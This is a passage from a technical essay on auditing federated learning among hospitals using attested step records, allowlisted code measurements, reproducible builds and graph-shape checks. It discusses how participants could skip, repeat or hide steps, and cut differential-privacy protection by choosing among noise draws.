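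Settings are easier to overlook. Suppose the specification requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the noise program takes this number as a setting at run time. If hospital 2 passes 0.001 instead, the code measurement is still e4b7...5a02. To detect this, the auditor compares the settings hash in the record with the hash of the agreed settings file. The files must match byte for byte, since writing the same learning rate as 1e-2 instead of 0.01 changes the hash.

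Alternatively, the measured code can enforce a limit. In Google's system, the operator can supply parameters at run time that never become public, so the published program must check any that matter. The sample policy in the paper by Daly and colleagues sets a maximum privacy loss of 0.58, measured in zCDP (a variant of differential privacy in which smaller numbers also mean stronger protection), and the program stops with an error if the loss would exceed it. An auditor can conclude that the loss was at most 0.58, which is enough to verify a promise about privacy. If the specification fixes the exact amount of noise, this limit isn't enough, because a hospital could add far too much and spoil the model.

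The settings that need checking depend on the claim. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Google system whose policies fix $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the DP algorithm. By design, the policies omit the exact limits on how much each upload can contribute, because the privacy guarantee does not depend on those values. The hospitals have promised one another a particular training procedure as well as privacy, so they also need evidence of the learning rate and the number of passes.

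For GPUs, the measured image can include PyTorch, Nvidia's libraries and the driver. A new version of any of these changes the measurement even if the training script is the same, which is useful because libraries can differ in how they round. The CPU's security processor does not measure the GPU's own firmware, so the GPU has to report on it separately. Either the step record includes a hash of this report, or the approved program checks the report before training and stops if the report is wrong.

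Tan and colleagues list six groups of facts that identify a training run, and a step record can hold most of them. The dataset commitment identifies the data, but the rule for sampling from it has to be in the code or the settings. The measurement covers the training code and its dependencies if they are in the image. The settings file contains the hyperparameters (values such as the learning rate and batch size), and the GPU's report covers the accelerator. The last group consists of the start and end times, a checksum of the training log and hashes of the outputs. The record already contains the output hashes, and the log can be added as another named output.

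The times at which steps ran are harder to establish. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which describes the design behind Google's system, points out that code in a TEE has difficulty getting a trustworthy time. A hospital that controls its machine's clock could make a step appear to have run last month.

Tan and colleagues also include random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates all its random choices, and suggest recording them as hashes. This is risky for the noise step because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Anyone with the record could hash them all, find the seed, regenerate the noise and subtract it. The noise program should generate a long seed itself and leave it out of the record.

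Unlike VerifiableFL, their proposal is meant as a checkpoint that admits, quarantines or blocks a model before an organisation uses it, based on signed claims about how the model was made. A signature identifies who made a claim, but a hospital could sign a false learning rate. A step record is stronger evidence because the measured program hashes the settings it receives.

### From source code to an accepted hash

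To connect a measurement with a program that people can read, somebody has to build the program from its source code and hash the result:

$$c = H(\mathrm{Build}(s, e))$$

Here $s$ is the source code and $e$ is the build environment, which includes the compiler, the libraries and sometimes the name of the build folder. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same $s$ and $e$ gets exactly the same bytes. A reviewer can then read $s$, build it and check that the result's measurement matches the one in the step record.

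In practice, researchers often cannot reproduce a program's measurement. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 programs for TEEs in *They don't care about this* and could reproduce the measurements of only ten. For 88 programs, the developers had published no source code, or no measurement or finished program to compare it with. Of the remaining 27, seven matched when the researchers followed the public instructions, and three more matched after the developers supplied missing details.

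Some of the mismatches had trivial causes. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for building shared ledgers, matched only once the researchers knew the name of the folder Microsoft had built it in. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, needed a different version of Linux from the documented one. Protected versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server can never match, because each build generates a new certificate and includes it in the measured code.

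The choice of build tools seems to affect whether a build can be reproduced. Among the non-academic projects, Wilde and colleagues could reproduce three of the seven that used tools designed to pin every dependency, but only three of the 57 that did not specify a build system. They also interviewed twelve developers of SGX software, ten of whom neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. The hospitals would do well to agree on a build environment before round 1 and have at least two parties build every program and compare the hashes.

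If a build isn't reproducible, the parties can run the compiler itself in a TEE, which signs a statement that this source produced that binary. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) did this for several large open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, and had to change only a few lines of the build files. The auditor must then trust the hardware that ran the build, because a forged attestation report could make a harmful program appear to have been built from harmless source code.

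The lower layers can be harder to trace than the program. The essay *Transparency has value* says that cloud companies all put their own firmware into customers' confidential virtual machines, and argues that they must either publish the firmware's source code or let customers supply their own firmware. If hospital 2 rents such a machine and the company publishes only the compiled firmware, the auditor can confirm that the firmware was the same in both rounds but cannot find out what it does.

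Once a reviewer has read the source and reproduced the hash, they can sign an endorsement. For the hospitals, it could have this form, where $sk_R$ is the reviewer's private key:

$$\mathrm{Sign}(sk_R,\; c \,\|\, k \,\|\, \text{source version} \,\|\, \text{specification})$$

Including the kind of step $k$ prevents anyone from presenting an endorsement of the aggregation program as approval to use that program for noise. Naming the specification prevents anyone from reusing the endorsement for a project with different rules. In Google's design, an endorsement is a signature over a program's hash, and devices can require signatures from several parties, such as an independent auditor. Eichner and colleagues note that the production system did not yet use this option.

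The last step is to publish the endorsement in a transparency log, a public list where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Eichner and colleagues first describe a simpler design, in which each phone receives an allowlist of hashes and records what it accepted. With that design, an outsider would have to inspect every phone to be sure of finding every program the phones might accept. If phones accept only programs with an entry in a public log, the outsider can read the log instead. With a log, the software company cannot show the hospitals one list and the auditor a longer one without leaving a trace.

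### Who maintains the list

Some of the TEE-based systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed fix the accepted measurements in a setup record before the first round. The hospitals and the software company could all sign this record, together with the specification and the hash of $w_0$. If the company could write the list alone, it could approve an aggregation program that favoured hospital 1, and a run using that program would pass the audit.

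Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few experts could rebuild programs and publish the measurements for others to use, so not everyone would have to review the code. An auditor can also apply a stricter list than the one the participants agreed on. For instance, a regulator might reject a program endorsed only by its developer.

Suppose the developers release a new version of the training program after round 1 to fix a flaw, and this version has a new measurement. If the list accepts both versions in every round, hospital 2 can keep using the old one and exploit the flaw. Each entry should therefore state the rounds for which it is valid, so that the old version passes in round 1 and only the new one passes in round 2. The auditor doesn't need a clock to check this, because the links between records show which round a step belongs to.

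Google's policies can also list several versions of the same processing pipeline, which lets engineers release a new version without changing the policy at the same time. Cheu and colleagues say that usually only one version processes a given upload. The reviewers still have to check them all, since the policy would permit any of them.

A flaw may also be discovered after the run. The hospital did nothing wrong by running the version that was valid at the time, but the flaw might let someone produce false records with an approved measurement, and the records carry no reliable date. The auditor can put more trust in records that a transparency log received before the flaw became known. Even these may be false, because an attacker may have known about the flaw earlier.

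For services that run continuously, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose giving endorsements an expiry date or having the log issue fresh proof that an entry is still the newest in its series. If the operator fetches this proof every day, users can be sure that the program they rely on is at most one day out of date.

The auditor could avoid updating the list by accepting any program signed with the developer's key. Eichner and colleagues include signing keys among the things a verifier can choose to trust. The auditor would then accept a security patch immediately, but would also accept every other program the developer signs, even if no one has reviewed it.

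### Programs whose source is secret

If a company refuses to publish its source code, its programs can still have entries on the allowlist, which lets the auditor confirm that all three hospitals ran the same program. Somebody has to inspect the program in private to find out what it does. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest depositing the build materials in storage outside the company's control, where auditors can examine them if they suspect a problem. The hospitals then have to take the auditor's word for what the program does.

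Exclaves are not guaranteed to hide their contents, so the software company could not count on keeping a training program secret from the hospitals that run it. The company could still withhold the source code of the aggregation program, which runs on its own machines.

An ordinary TEE is designed to hide the program as well as the data. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, built a system on SGX in which a public checker of about 2,000 lines inspects a secret program before letting it run. The compiler inserts safety checks into the secret program, and the checker confirms that they are all present. Programs ran about 20% slower on average with all the protections switched on. An auditor needs to approve only the checker's measurement. The checker enforces rules such as not writing data outside the protected memory, but it would not show that a secret aggregation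 program computes the correct mean.

Google's design instead restricts where secret code can run. Differential privacy protects a user whatever that user's data contains, so a secret function may process one user's data at a time before a public program adds the noise. The public program must erase the function's memory between users, because the function could otherwise copy one person's data into many people's contributions. The hospitals could similarly use a public noise program that limits the size of each change and then adds noise in proportion to the limit. This would protect a hospital's contribution even if nobody knew how the training program had produced it, but it would provide no evidence that the hospital had made five passes over its data.

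### An approved program can still be wrong

The main objection to allowlists is that a matching hash shows which program ran, but not whether it is correct. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues make this point about confidential computing in general. If the approved noise program contains a mistake, every hospital that runs it will pass the check and get too little protection.

A short sample program in the paper by Daly and colleagues illustrates the difference. It adds up values from randomly selected devices, adds a random whole number from −10 to 10, and releases the result. Suppose an attacker knows everything except whether one person contributed 0 or 1, so the true total is either 500 or 501. If the program releases 490, the person must have contributed 0, because the lowest possible result from 501 is 491. When the true total is 500, the program releases 490 with probability 1/21. Therefore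 $\delta$, roughly the probability that a privacy guarantee fails, is at least 1/21, or about 0.048, for one release. An example query in the paper by Eichner and colleagues sets $\delta$ to 0.00000001. The sample program is only meant to demonstrate the programming interface, but if someone approved it as a noise step, its measurement would match every time.

Publishing the source code would let any specialist spot this mistake quickly, but subtler mistakes can last for years in code that anyone can read. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) concedes that transparency does not guarantee security and cites serious flaws in open-source software, but argues that public scrutiny can help people find and fix flaws faster. Publishing a program's code lets people check it but gives the auditor no evidence that anyone competent has done so.

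An independent review provides some of that evidence. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined selected parts of Private AI Compute, Google's service for running AI models in protected machines. Its work included reviewing one server's source code and the method for matching programs to the transparency log. Such a review covers only the components and versions examined, so a later update has a new measurement and no review. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider it unrealistic to delay every security patch until users have reviewed it. They would publish the patch with a signed claim and let auditors examine it later, so that anyone who approves bad code can be held responsible. This may deter a dishonest developer, but it cannot restore the privacy of patients whose data has already leaked.

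Reviewers can check code more thoroughly when there is less of it. Google's system starts its protected machines with firmware that, according to Eichner and colleagues, a single expert can review in full. Google is also developing a deliberately limited library for aggregation and noise. The hospitals' noise, aggregation and model update programs could be similarly small, but their training program could not, because it needs PyTorch, the GPU libraries and an operating system. Google's framework offers a version without Linux for high-security uses, but it is slower and doesn't support accelerators. A short program can also implement the wrong algorithm, as the one-page sample program with too little noise does.

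Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written statement for every possible input. Guo and colleagues suggest combining VerifiableFL with proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that a simple checker can verify. In 2020, Liu and colleagues considered this impractical inside SGX, since a proof could be a thousand times larger than the program and the tools worked poorly on programs with more than about 10,000 instructions. Those figures are weak evidence of what is possible now.

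For the aggregation program, one could prove that the output always equals $\sum_k (n_k/n)\Delta_k$, within a stated rounding error. This proof would rule out a program that secretly drops hospital 3. It would not show that hospital 3 has the 100 patients it reports, or that weighting by patient numbers was a sensible choice. A proof about the training program would also not show that the data had not been tampered with, since a correct program also learns from poisoned records.

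## Comparing the recorded graph with the expected round structure

From the step records, an auditor builds a graph of the run, called the recorded graph. Each record is a node, and an edge joins two records when an output hash in the first matches an input hash in the second. A run can break the protocol even if every program in this graph is on the allowlist and every input has a known origin. Suppose hospital 2 sends the result of T(2,1) straight to the software company without adding noise. The training and aggregation programs are both approved, and the training output's hash matches an aggregation input's hash, so the only sign of the deviation is the missing noise step between them. Guo and colleagues consider such deviations more subtle than tampering with a file in transit. A tampered file leaves an input hash that matches no recorded output, whereas here the graph still looks complete.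 To catch them, the auditor compares the recorded graph's shape with that of an expected graph.

### From the specification to the expected graph

The expected graph has a slot for every step that the protocol specification requires. Each slot has a kind, which determines which allowlist line applies, and a list of named inputs with the required source of each. In the table, C(k) is the run of the cleaning program at hospital k.

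| Slot | Allowlist line | Named input | Required origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(k) | cleaning | original records | outside the graph |
| T(k,t) | training | global model | M(t−1), or the agreed $w_0$ in round 1 |
| | | training data | C(k) |
| D(k,t) | noise | local update | T(k,t) |
| A(t) | aggregation | three noised updates | D(1,t), D(2,t) and D(3,t) |
| M(t) | model update | weighted mean | A(t) |
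| | | previous model | M(t−1), or the agreed $w_0$ in round 1 |

Two rounds give 19 slots (three for cleaning and sixteen for the rounds) and 24 edges. With $K$ hospitals and $R$ rounds, there are $K + R(2K+2)$ slots and $R(3K+1) + (R-1)(K+1)$ edges.

The recorded graph has the right shape if the auditor can assign a record $\rho(s)$ to every slot $s$ so that its code fits the slot and its inputs come from the right places:

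$$c(\rho(s)) \in L(\mathrm{kind}(s))$$

$$\mathit{in}_i(\rho(s)) = \mathit{out}(\rho(p)) \quad \text{whenever input } i \text{ of slot } s \text{ must come from slot } p$$

The output of $\rho(M(2))$ must also be the hash of the finished model. Inputs from outside the graph must match any hashes the parties agreed on, and no record may have inputs that its slot doesn't provide for.

The parties can draw this graph before round 1 because it contains no hashes of intermediate results. D(2,1) must receive exactly the update that T(2,1) produces, whatever that update is. The small rounding differences that prevent the training from being repeated exactly therefore don't affect this check.

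If the run continues until the model stops improving, the number of rounds isn't known in advance. The specification therefore describes one round, and the auditor repeats that pattern for as many rounds as the run had. This check alone would let the company stop at whichever model it prefers. To prevent that, each round also needs an evaluation step that records the model's score, so the auditor can check that the company stopped when the stopping rule required.

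### Walking back from the final model

Comparing two unlabelled graphs can mean trying many ways of pairing their nodes. There are 19!, or about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$, ways to put nineteen records into nineteen slots. The auditor doesn't have to search through them, because the kinds and hashes leave almost no choice. The walk starts from the hash of $w_2$:

```
hash of w2        made by a record with code 19ac...d8c3   fits M(2)
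  weighted mean   made by a record with code 83d1...fe46   fits A(2)
    noised update made by a record with code e4b7...5a02   fits D(2,2)
      local update made by a record with code 71fa...c23e  fits T(2,2)
        global model:  continue at M(1)
        training data: continue at C(2)
```

At each point, the auditor knows which slot comes next and looks up the one hash that should lead there. Guo and colleagues mention in a footnote that the auditor can tell from the job's structure which records should connect, and so needn't compare them all.

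Some slots can be reached by several routes. For example, M(1) supplies the global model to all three training steps in round 2 and the previous model to M(2), so all four routes must lead to the same hash.

The three branches that meet in A(1) look alike because the hospitals run the same kinds of step. The auditor can tell which branch belongs to hospital 3 by using the signature that each participant adds to its records, or by following a branch back to its dataset commitment.

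The walk should take little time. Guo and colleagues generated artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, and an ordinary virtual machine with four virtual processors verified the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds. That time doesn't include comparing the graph with an expected one. A run of that size with the hospitals' round structure would have about 400,000 edges, and the auditor has to follow each only once.

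### Writing the expected steps down

Software developers already have a notation for expected graphs. The open-source framework in-toto lets users check that software went through the steps its developers planned. The project owner signs a layout, which names each step, the keys that may sign for it, the files it should receive (materials) and the files it should produce (products). Whoever carries out a step signs a link, which contains hashes of the actual materials and products.

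The in-toto *Layout Creation Example* has one step that downloads the source code and may create only a single file. A developer, Bob, then updates the version number, and a rule requires the files he starts from to match the products of the download. An earlier version of in-toto's specification says that following a layout results in steps with "their materials and products correctly linked together", which is also what the hospitals' auditor is looking for.

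In in-toto's terms, the slot D(2,1) could look like this, if the noise level is part of the measured code:

```
step:      noise, hospital 2, round 1
keys:      hospital 2
materials: REQUIRE  local_update
           MATCH    local_update WITH PRODUCTS FROM (training, hospital 2, round 1)
           DISALLOW *
products:  CREATE   noised_update
           DISALLOW *
```

Files are allowed by default, so in-toto recommends ending the rules for most steps with DISALLOW *. MATCH approves the files that fit and ignores the rest. Without a DISALLOW rule after it, hospital 2 could give the noise program an update that no training step had produced, and the check would still pass. REQUIRE makes the check fail if a specified file is missing. A layout for A(1) needs three REQUIRE rules, because an aggregation step with only two updates would otherwise satisfy every MATCH rule.

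The in-toto framework cannot check whether a layout is strict enough. According to its specification, a project owner can write a layout that involves no code review.

Hospital 2 could sign a link for a noise step that it never ran, so the hospitals would do better to keep only the layout, to describe the expected graph, and replace the links with step records. Tan and colleagues already use in-toto's format for their claims about training runs. They tie each claim to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

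A layout can consist of a single step, as in Clausner's (2024) example, where the holder of one key compiles a program from its source files. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, apply the same idea to training. Users of their platform upload a model, a dataset and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and results, and signs an in-toto link. It also produces a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into the model. Anyone can then ask the platform to check the signatures, the layout and the rules for files, or to compare a file with its recorded hash.

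Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. But the bill covers only the training step, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking several bills into a full history to future work.

AIBoMGen relies on a neutral platform instead of special hardware. This suits a company willing to hand over its data, but the hospitals would have to upload their patients' records. If each hospital ran its own copy, it would be vouching for itself. *Atlas* (2025), by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, uses protected hardware to record a model's history through several stages. According to the paper, its checks would likely need to be extended for federated learning, to handle partial model updates and differential privacy.

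### What each deviation looks like in the graph

When hospital 2 skips the noise step in round 1, A(1) lists d370...8f6b, the hash of the update without noise, among its inputs. Slot D(2,1) must hold a record from the "noise" line of the allowlist, but this hash comes from T(2,1), which has the training program's measurement. The auditor sees an edge directly from training to aggregation. Hospital 2 could also run the noise program and discard the result, which would give the run the expected nineteen records. This would fool an auditor who only counted records, but A(1) would still list the same hash.

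If the company leaves hospital 3 out of A(1), the aggregation record has two inputs instead of three, and no step uses the output of D(3,1). In the earlier numerical example, the other two weights become 600/900 and 300/900, and the parameter rises from 2.0 to 2.30 instead of 2.22. If the company fills the gap with a second copy of hospital 1's update, the record has three inputs, but two of them lead back to D(1,1) and none to hospital 3.

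The company gets the same 2.30 if it includes hospital 3's update but gives it a weight of zero. All the edges are still correct, because an edge shows that an update reached the aggregation program, but not how much it counted. The auditor therefore has to look for this deviation in the program's code or in the hash of the weights the program received.

To save a round of training, hospital 2 could send its round 1 update again in round 2. A(2) then has an input from D(2,1), and that edge crosses from round 1 into round 2. The hospital can hide this a little better by running the noise program again on the old output of T(2,1). The new noise gives a new hash, so A(2) seems to have received three fresh updates. To find the problem, the auditor has to go back one more step, to the training record behind the update. That record lists 9c41...e07a, the hash of $w_0$, although training in round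 2 should have started from $w_1$. The free-rider's trick of submitting $w_1 - w_0$ fails sooner, because no approved program performs this subtraction.

An old update could also come from a different run. If the hospitals repeat the project next year with the same $w_0$ and data, Hospital 2's old records for round 1 would fit the new graph, because nothing the hardware signed identifies the run. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on a new run number at the start and making it a named input of every step.

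If the company sends hospital 2 a tailored model instead of $w_1$, T(2,2) lists a different global model from T(1,2) and T(3,2), and no record has that model as its output. The company could create a genuine record of the model's origin by running the approved aggregation and update programs a second time, on hospital 2's contribution alone. There would then be two different models for the slot M(1), which can hold only one.

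The graph doesn't always show who is responsible. When T(2,2) lists a model of unknown origin, the company may have sent the wrong one, or hospital 2 may have altered the right one after it arrived. Hospital 2 can defend itself if the company has to sign the hash of every model it sends. No later training step would reveal a tailored version of the finished model, $w_2$, so each hospital has to compare its copy with the hash in M(2).

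An auditor can detect changes to a dataset in a similar way. C(2) supplies the data for both T(2,1) and T(2,2), so both should list 5be2...14d9. If hospital 2 alters its dataset after seeing $w_1$, the second training step lists a different hash. The hospital could run the cleaning program on the altered dataset so that the new hash comes from an approved step, but the graph would then contain a second cleaning step that the expected graph doesn't have. If the specification allows hospitals to add new patients between rounds, the expected graph has to allow that second step. The hospital's graph then passes, and the auditor can't tell real new patients from invented ones.

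If hospital 2 never cleans its data, no cleaning record has a806...77f1 as its output, so the walk stops at T(2,1) and the slot C(2) stays empty.

In the cleaning test by Guo and colleagues, the attested cleaning step took 257 seconds per dataset and added 2% to GPT-2 training. That overhead is manageable, but the test didn't cover the audit. Their whole evaluation measured speed and storage, and they report no trial in which a participant skipped a step and an auditor had to detect it. They instead argue from the graph that the audit reveals such deviations. This argument is straightforward for a run with fixed participants and rounds, but many real runs are less orderly.

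### Offline or left out?

Suppose hospital 3's server crashes during round 1 and the company goes ahead with two updates. A(1) then looks exactly as it would if the company had left hospital 3 out on purpose. The other records narrow down the explanations only a little. If there is no record of T(3,1), hospital 3 probably didn't finish training, although it may be withholding the record. If D(3,1) exists but no step used its output, the update may have been lost in transit or arrived too late, or the company may have received it on time and ignored it.

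Cryptographic proofs have the same problem. In *PoCoFL*, George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) also consider a group of hospitals. The aggregator must prove that it used every contribution on a recorded list exactly once and with the right weight. This rules out omissions and duplicates within the list, but it can't detect that a contribution was left off the list. They suggest a public append-only log, or another auditable way to submit contributions, as an additional safeguard.

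Rizzini and colleagues include such a log in their general model of a verifiable run. Clients enter their submissions themselves, and the aggregator separately records which ones it admitted. Hospital 3 could publish the hash of its noised update in the log before the company runs A(1). If the hash is in the log but not among the inputs of A(1), the company has to explain why.

The company could still claim that it received only the hash and not the update. A signed receipt would refute this, but the company can refuse to issue one. Hospital 3 could instead upload its noised update to storage that the auditor can also read.

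The parties also need to agree on what happens when a hospital really is offline. They could require all three hospitals in every round, which leaves only one acceptable shape for the graph. Any absence would then be a violation, and the company would have to repeat the round or end the run. This rule makes the audit simple but lets any one hospital block the project.

If any two of the three hospitals are enough for a round, each round has four acceptable sets of participants: all three, or any one of the three pairs. Two rounds then allow $4^2 = 16$ different graphs, and ten rounds allow $4^{10}$, or more than a million. One of these graphs leaves hospital 3 out of every round, so a company that wanted to bias the model against hospital 3's patients could exclude that hospital throughout the run and still pass the audit.

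A further rule can remove most of this freedom. If each hospital may miss at most one of the ten rounds, only 1,021 of the million graphs remain, and hospital 3 takes part in at least nine rounds in each. The specification could also require an absent hospital to sign a statement confirming its absence before the absence is excused. The company then couldn't leave hospital 3 out deliberately and report it as a crash without that hospital's help.

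The same trade-off applies to every exception. A run passes the shape check if its graph belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, the set of graphs that the specification allows. An exception for honest mishaps adds graphs to $\mathcal{G}$ that a dishonest participant can also produce.

### Updates that arrive in a later round

Asynchronous training has no fixed rounds in which devices wait for each other. Daly and colleagues describe Papaya, a system from Meta in which devices compute their updates independently. The server weights each update and adds it to the global model, so slow devices don't delay the others.

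If the hospitals worked this way, hospital 3 might still be training on $w_0$ when the others had moved on to $w_1$. Its update would then go into A(2). This would be legitimate, but it would create an edge from D(3,1) to A(2), the same kind of edge that revealed hospital 2's reused update, so the auditor could no longer reject an edge just because it crosses from one round to another.

Two narrower rules can replace the old one. Each trained update may pass through the noise program only once, and each noised update may enter only one aggregation. The specification also limits how old an update can be. If an update in A(t) started from model $w_{t-1-j}$, its staleness is $j$, and the rule is

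$$0 \le j \le s$$

for some agreed limit $s$. The auditor finds $j$ by walking back from the update to the model it started from. With $s = 1$, hospital 3's late update passes. Hospital 2's old update has the same staleness, but it fails because it has already gone into A(1).

These rules give a dishonest hospital more opportunity to cheat than fixed rounds do. Hospital 3 could finish training on time, hold back its update until it has seen $w_1$, and then decide whether to submit it or train again. The graph would be the same as if its computers had been slow. A larger $s$ gives a hospital more time to wait and more old models to choose from.

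### Who chose the participants?

Many systems use only some participants in each round. In *FL-OA* (2026), for example, the server picks a random subset of devices to reduce communication. If a company picks ten of a hundred hospitals, the recorded graph shows which ten took part, but not whether the choice was random.

An auditor could count how often each hospital appears, but this reveals only a strong or long-lasting bias. Suppose the company secretly raises hospital 1's chance of selection from 10% to 15%. The expected number of appearances rises from 1 to 1.5 over ten rounds, which nobody would notice, and from 100 to 150 over a thousand rounds. A count of 150 is more than five standard deviations above 100, so it would be very hard to explain as chance.

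Making selection a separate step would give better evidence. An approved program would take the list of registered hospitals and a random seed, and output ten names. The aggregation program would receive these names as one of its inputs, and the auditor could compare them with the ten branches that lead into that program.

The company must not be able to choose the seed, or to rerun the program with new seeds until it likes the result. To prevent this, each hospital could commit to a random number before the run starts. Once all the commitments are public, the hospitals reveal their numbers, and each round's seed is a hash of all the numbers and the round number. The last hospital to reveal its number can work out the selections in advance and might refuse to continue if it dislikes them, so the specification must also state what happens if a hospital refuses.

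Google's new system separates collecting data from choosing participants. Daly and colleagues explain that all devices upload their encrypted data before training begins. The system can then schedule every device to take part equally often, with its turns as far apart as possible. A typical training program keeps this schedule in the signed recovery data it uses to resume after a failure.

The schedule matters for privacy as well as fairness. In Google's older system, a phone could contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. Engineers used round completion times to calculate two numbers that affect the privacy loss: the smallest gap between one phone's contributions and the largest number of rounds a phone could have joined. An auditor could read both directly from the hospitals' graph, provided that every participant in it is a real and separate hospital.

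### The seven integrity claims

Rizzini and colleagues distinguish seven claims that a verifiable federated learning system can support, four about clients (CL) and three about the aggregator (AG). They counted how many of the 13 systems they surveyed address each one. The last column of the table shows how the claims apply to the hospitals' audit.

| Claim | What must be true | Systems | What supports it in the hospitals' audit |
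|---|---|---|---|
| CL1, data binding | the update belongs to the dataset that the client registered | 2 | edges |
| CL2, local training | the client followed the agreed training rule, starting from the right model | 6 | code and edges |
| CL3, admissibility | the update meets the agreed limits, such as a maximum size or added noise | 5 | code, plus the edge from noise to aggregation |
| CL4, uniqueness | nobody can reuse the evidence in another round or run | 1 | edges between rounds; neither between runs, without a run number |
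| AG1, admission | the aggregator admitted exactly the submissions that pass the agreed check | 2 | neither, unless the specification fixes who takes part |
| AG2, aggregation | the aggregator combined the admitted updates correctly and updated the model | 10 | code and edges |
| AG3, consistency | the aggregator cannot show different results to different parties | 3 | edges for models used in later training; otherwise neither |

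Several of these claims are weak on their own. If hospital 2 satisfies CL2 but not CL1, it trained correctly on some dataset, but not necessarily the one it registered. CL3 alone doesn't show that the hospital trained at all, because anyone can make up a list of numbers that stays within the limits. Even strong evidence about the hospitals is of little use if the company can combine their updates incorrectly.

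Rizzini and colleagues consider CL1, CL4, AG1 and AG3 comparatively easy to implement, yet they find no system that supports all four. Their overhead comparison still lists a VerifiableFL figure for each of the seven claims. These figures are not good evidence that VerifiableFL meets the claims, or of how much overhead meeting them adds. The comparison is supposed to give the overhead of making each claim verifiable, and it lists 866 seconds per client and round for CL2. But Guo and colleagues report 8,659 seconds of GPT-2 training over ten rounds, so the 866 seconds are the training time itself. The 2.9 seconds for AG3 likewise match the per-round time of the model update step, and running that step doesn't prevent the company from showing different results to different people.

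For AG1, Rizzini and colleagues note that an auditor can use VerifiableFL's graph to detect dropped contributions afterwards. This is true if the specification requires hospital 3 to take part in every round. If participation is optional, the graph shows which updates the company used, and the auditor needs the submission log to find out which ones it should have used.

AG3 also needs a shared log. The company could prepare two sets of records, one with hospital 3 taking part and one without, and show the first to hospital 3 and the second to a regulator. If the rule requires only two hospitals, both sets could pass every check on code and edges. If the company has to publish the hash of each new model in a log that everyone reads, hospital 3 and the regulator can see that one of the sets doesn't match the log.

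## Repeated, hidden and forked runs

The code and edge checks use only the records that participants hand over. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a record proves only that its step ran at least once. If hospital 2 runs the noise program fifty times in round 1 and hands over one of the records, that record is accurate and passes every check.

### Authentic records and complete records

Let $R$ be the set of records that the hardware signed during the run, and $S$ the set that reaches the auditor. The records are authentic if every member of $S$ has a valid signature, so that $S \subseteq R$. They are complete if $S = R$. The auditor can use the signatures to check that the records are authentic, but not to tell whether any are missing.

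VerifiableFL stores its records with a service that nobody has to trust. Guo and colleagues argue that a withheld record would reveal itself through inconsistencies among the others. This is true only if a later step used its output. The auditor notices that record $x$ is missing if some record $y$ in $S$ has an input that came from it,

$$\mathit{in}(y) \cap \mathit{out}(x) \neq \emptyset,$$

or if $x$ produced the finished model. When hospital 2 withholds the record of D(2,1), A(1) has an input of unknown origin. When it withholds the records of 49 noise runs whose results it deleted, every remaining input still has a source. A participant can hide a whole branch of training, noise and aggregation in the same way, as long as nothing in the branch leads to $w_2$.

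Hospital 2 can even avoid creating the 49 records. An exclave doesn't hide its memory from the operator, so the hospital can read the noise as the program draws it and switch the machine off before the program requests a signature. The auditor could then have every existing record without knowing about every run.

These missing runs matter because the hospital's choice among them affects the model, even though none of their data reaches it. VerifiableFL is meant to detect any deviation that influences the final model, and picking one result out of fifty is such a deviation. Guo and colleagues work through five kinds of claim that an auditor can check, but none involves a repeated step.

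### The smallest of k draws

Suppose one parameter changes by 0.10 in T(2,1), and the noise program adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $b = 0.1$. This distribution is symmetric around zero, and the size of the noise $Z$ follows

$$\Pr(|Z| > x) = e^{-x/b},$$

which gives an average size of $b$. Hospital 2 runs the program five times and gets −0.14, 0.07, 0.21, −0.02 and 0.09. It submits the fourth result, 0.08, which is very close to the true change. The auditor sees one noise record with the right code and the right input.

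With $k$ draws, the smallest size exceeds $x$ only if all $k$ sizes do:

$$\Pr(\min_j |Z_j| > x) = \left(e^{-x/b}\right)^k = e^{-kx/b}$$

The average size of the noise that the hospital submits is therefore

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kx/b}\,dx = \frac{b}{k}.$$

Positive and negative noise remain equally likely, so the selected noise again has a Laplace distribution, with scale $b/k$ instead of $b$. If one patient's record can change the parameter by at most $s$, Laplace noise gives a privacy guarantee of $\epsilon = s/b$. After the selection, the guarantee is only $ks/b$, which is $k$ times weaker. For $s = 0.1$:

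| Draws | Average size of the submitted noise | Actual $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 100 |

The extra draws can be quick. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the noise step took about two minutes per round for GPT-2 but only about two seconds for the image classifier VGG9. Nine extra draws for VGG9 would take less than twenty seconds.

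Picking the noise draw by its overall size has almost no effect in a large model, because large and small values average out across the parameters. If each of GPT-2's 124 million parameters receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise vector has a length of about 11,100$\sigma$, which varies by only about 0.7$\sigma$ between draws. The shortest of 1,000 draws is about 0.02% shorter than average.

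Hospital 2 would do better to select for a narrower effect. It could choose a direction of parameter change that makes the model flag more of the hospital's patients, then keep the noise draw that moves the model furthest in that direction. A single random draw moves it by zero on average, while the best of 1,000 moves it by about 3.2$\sigma$. The hospital could also test each noised model on its own patients and submit the best, or repeat the training itself with the records in a different random order.

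### A company that repeats a round

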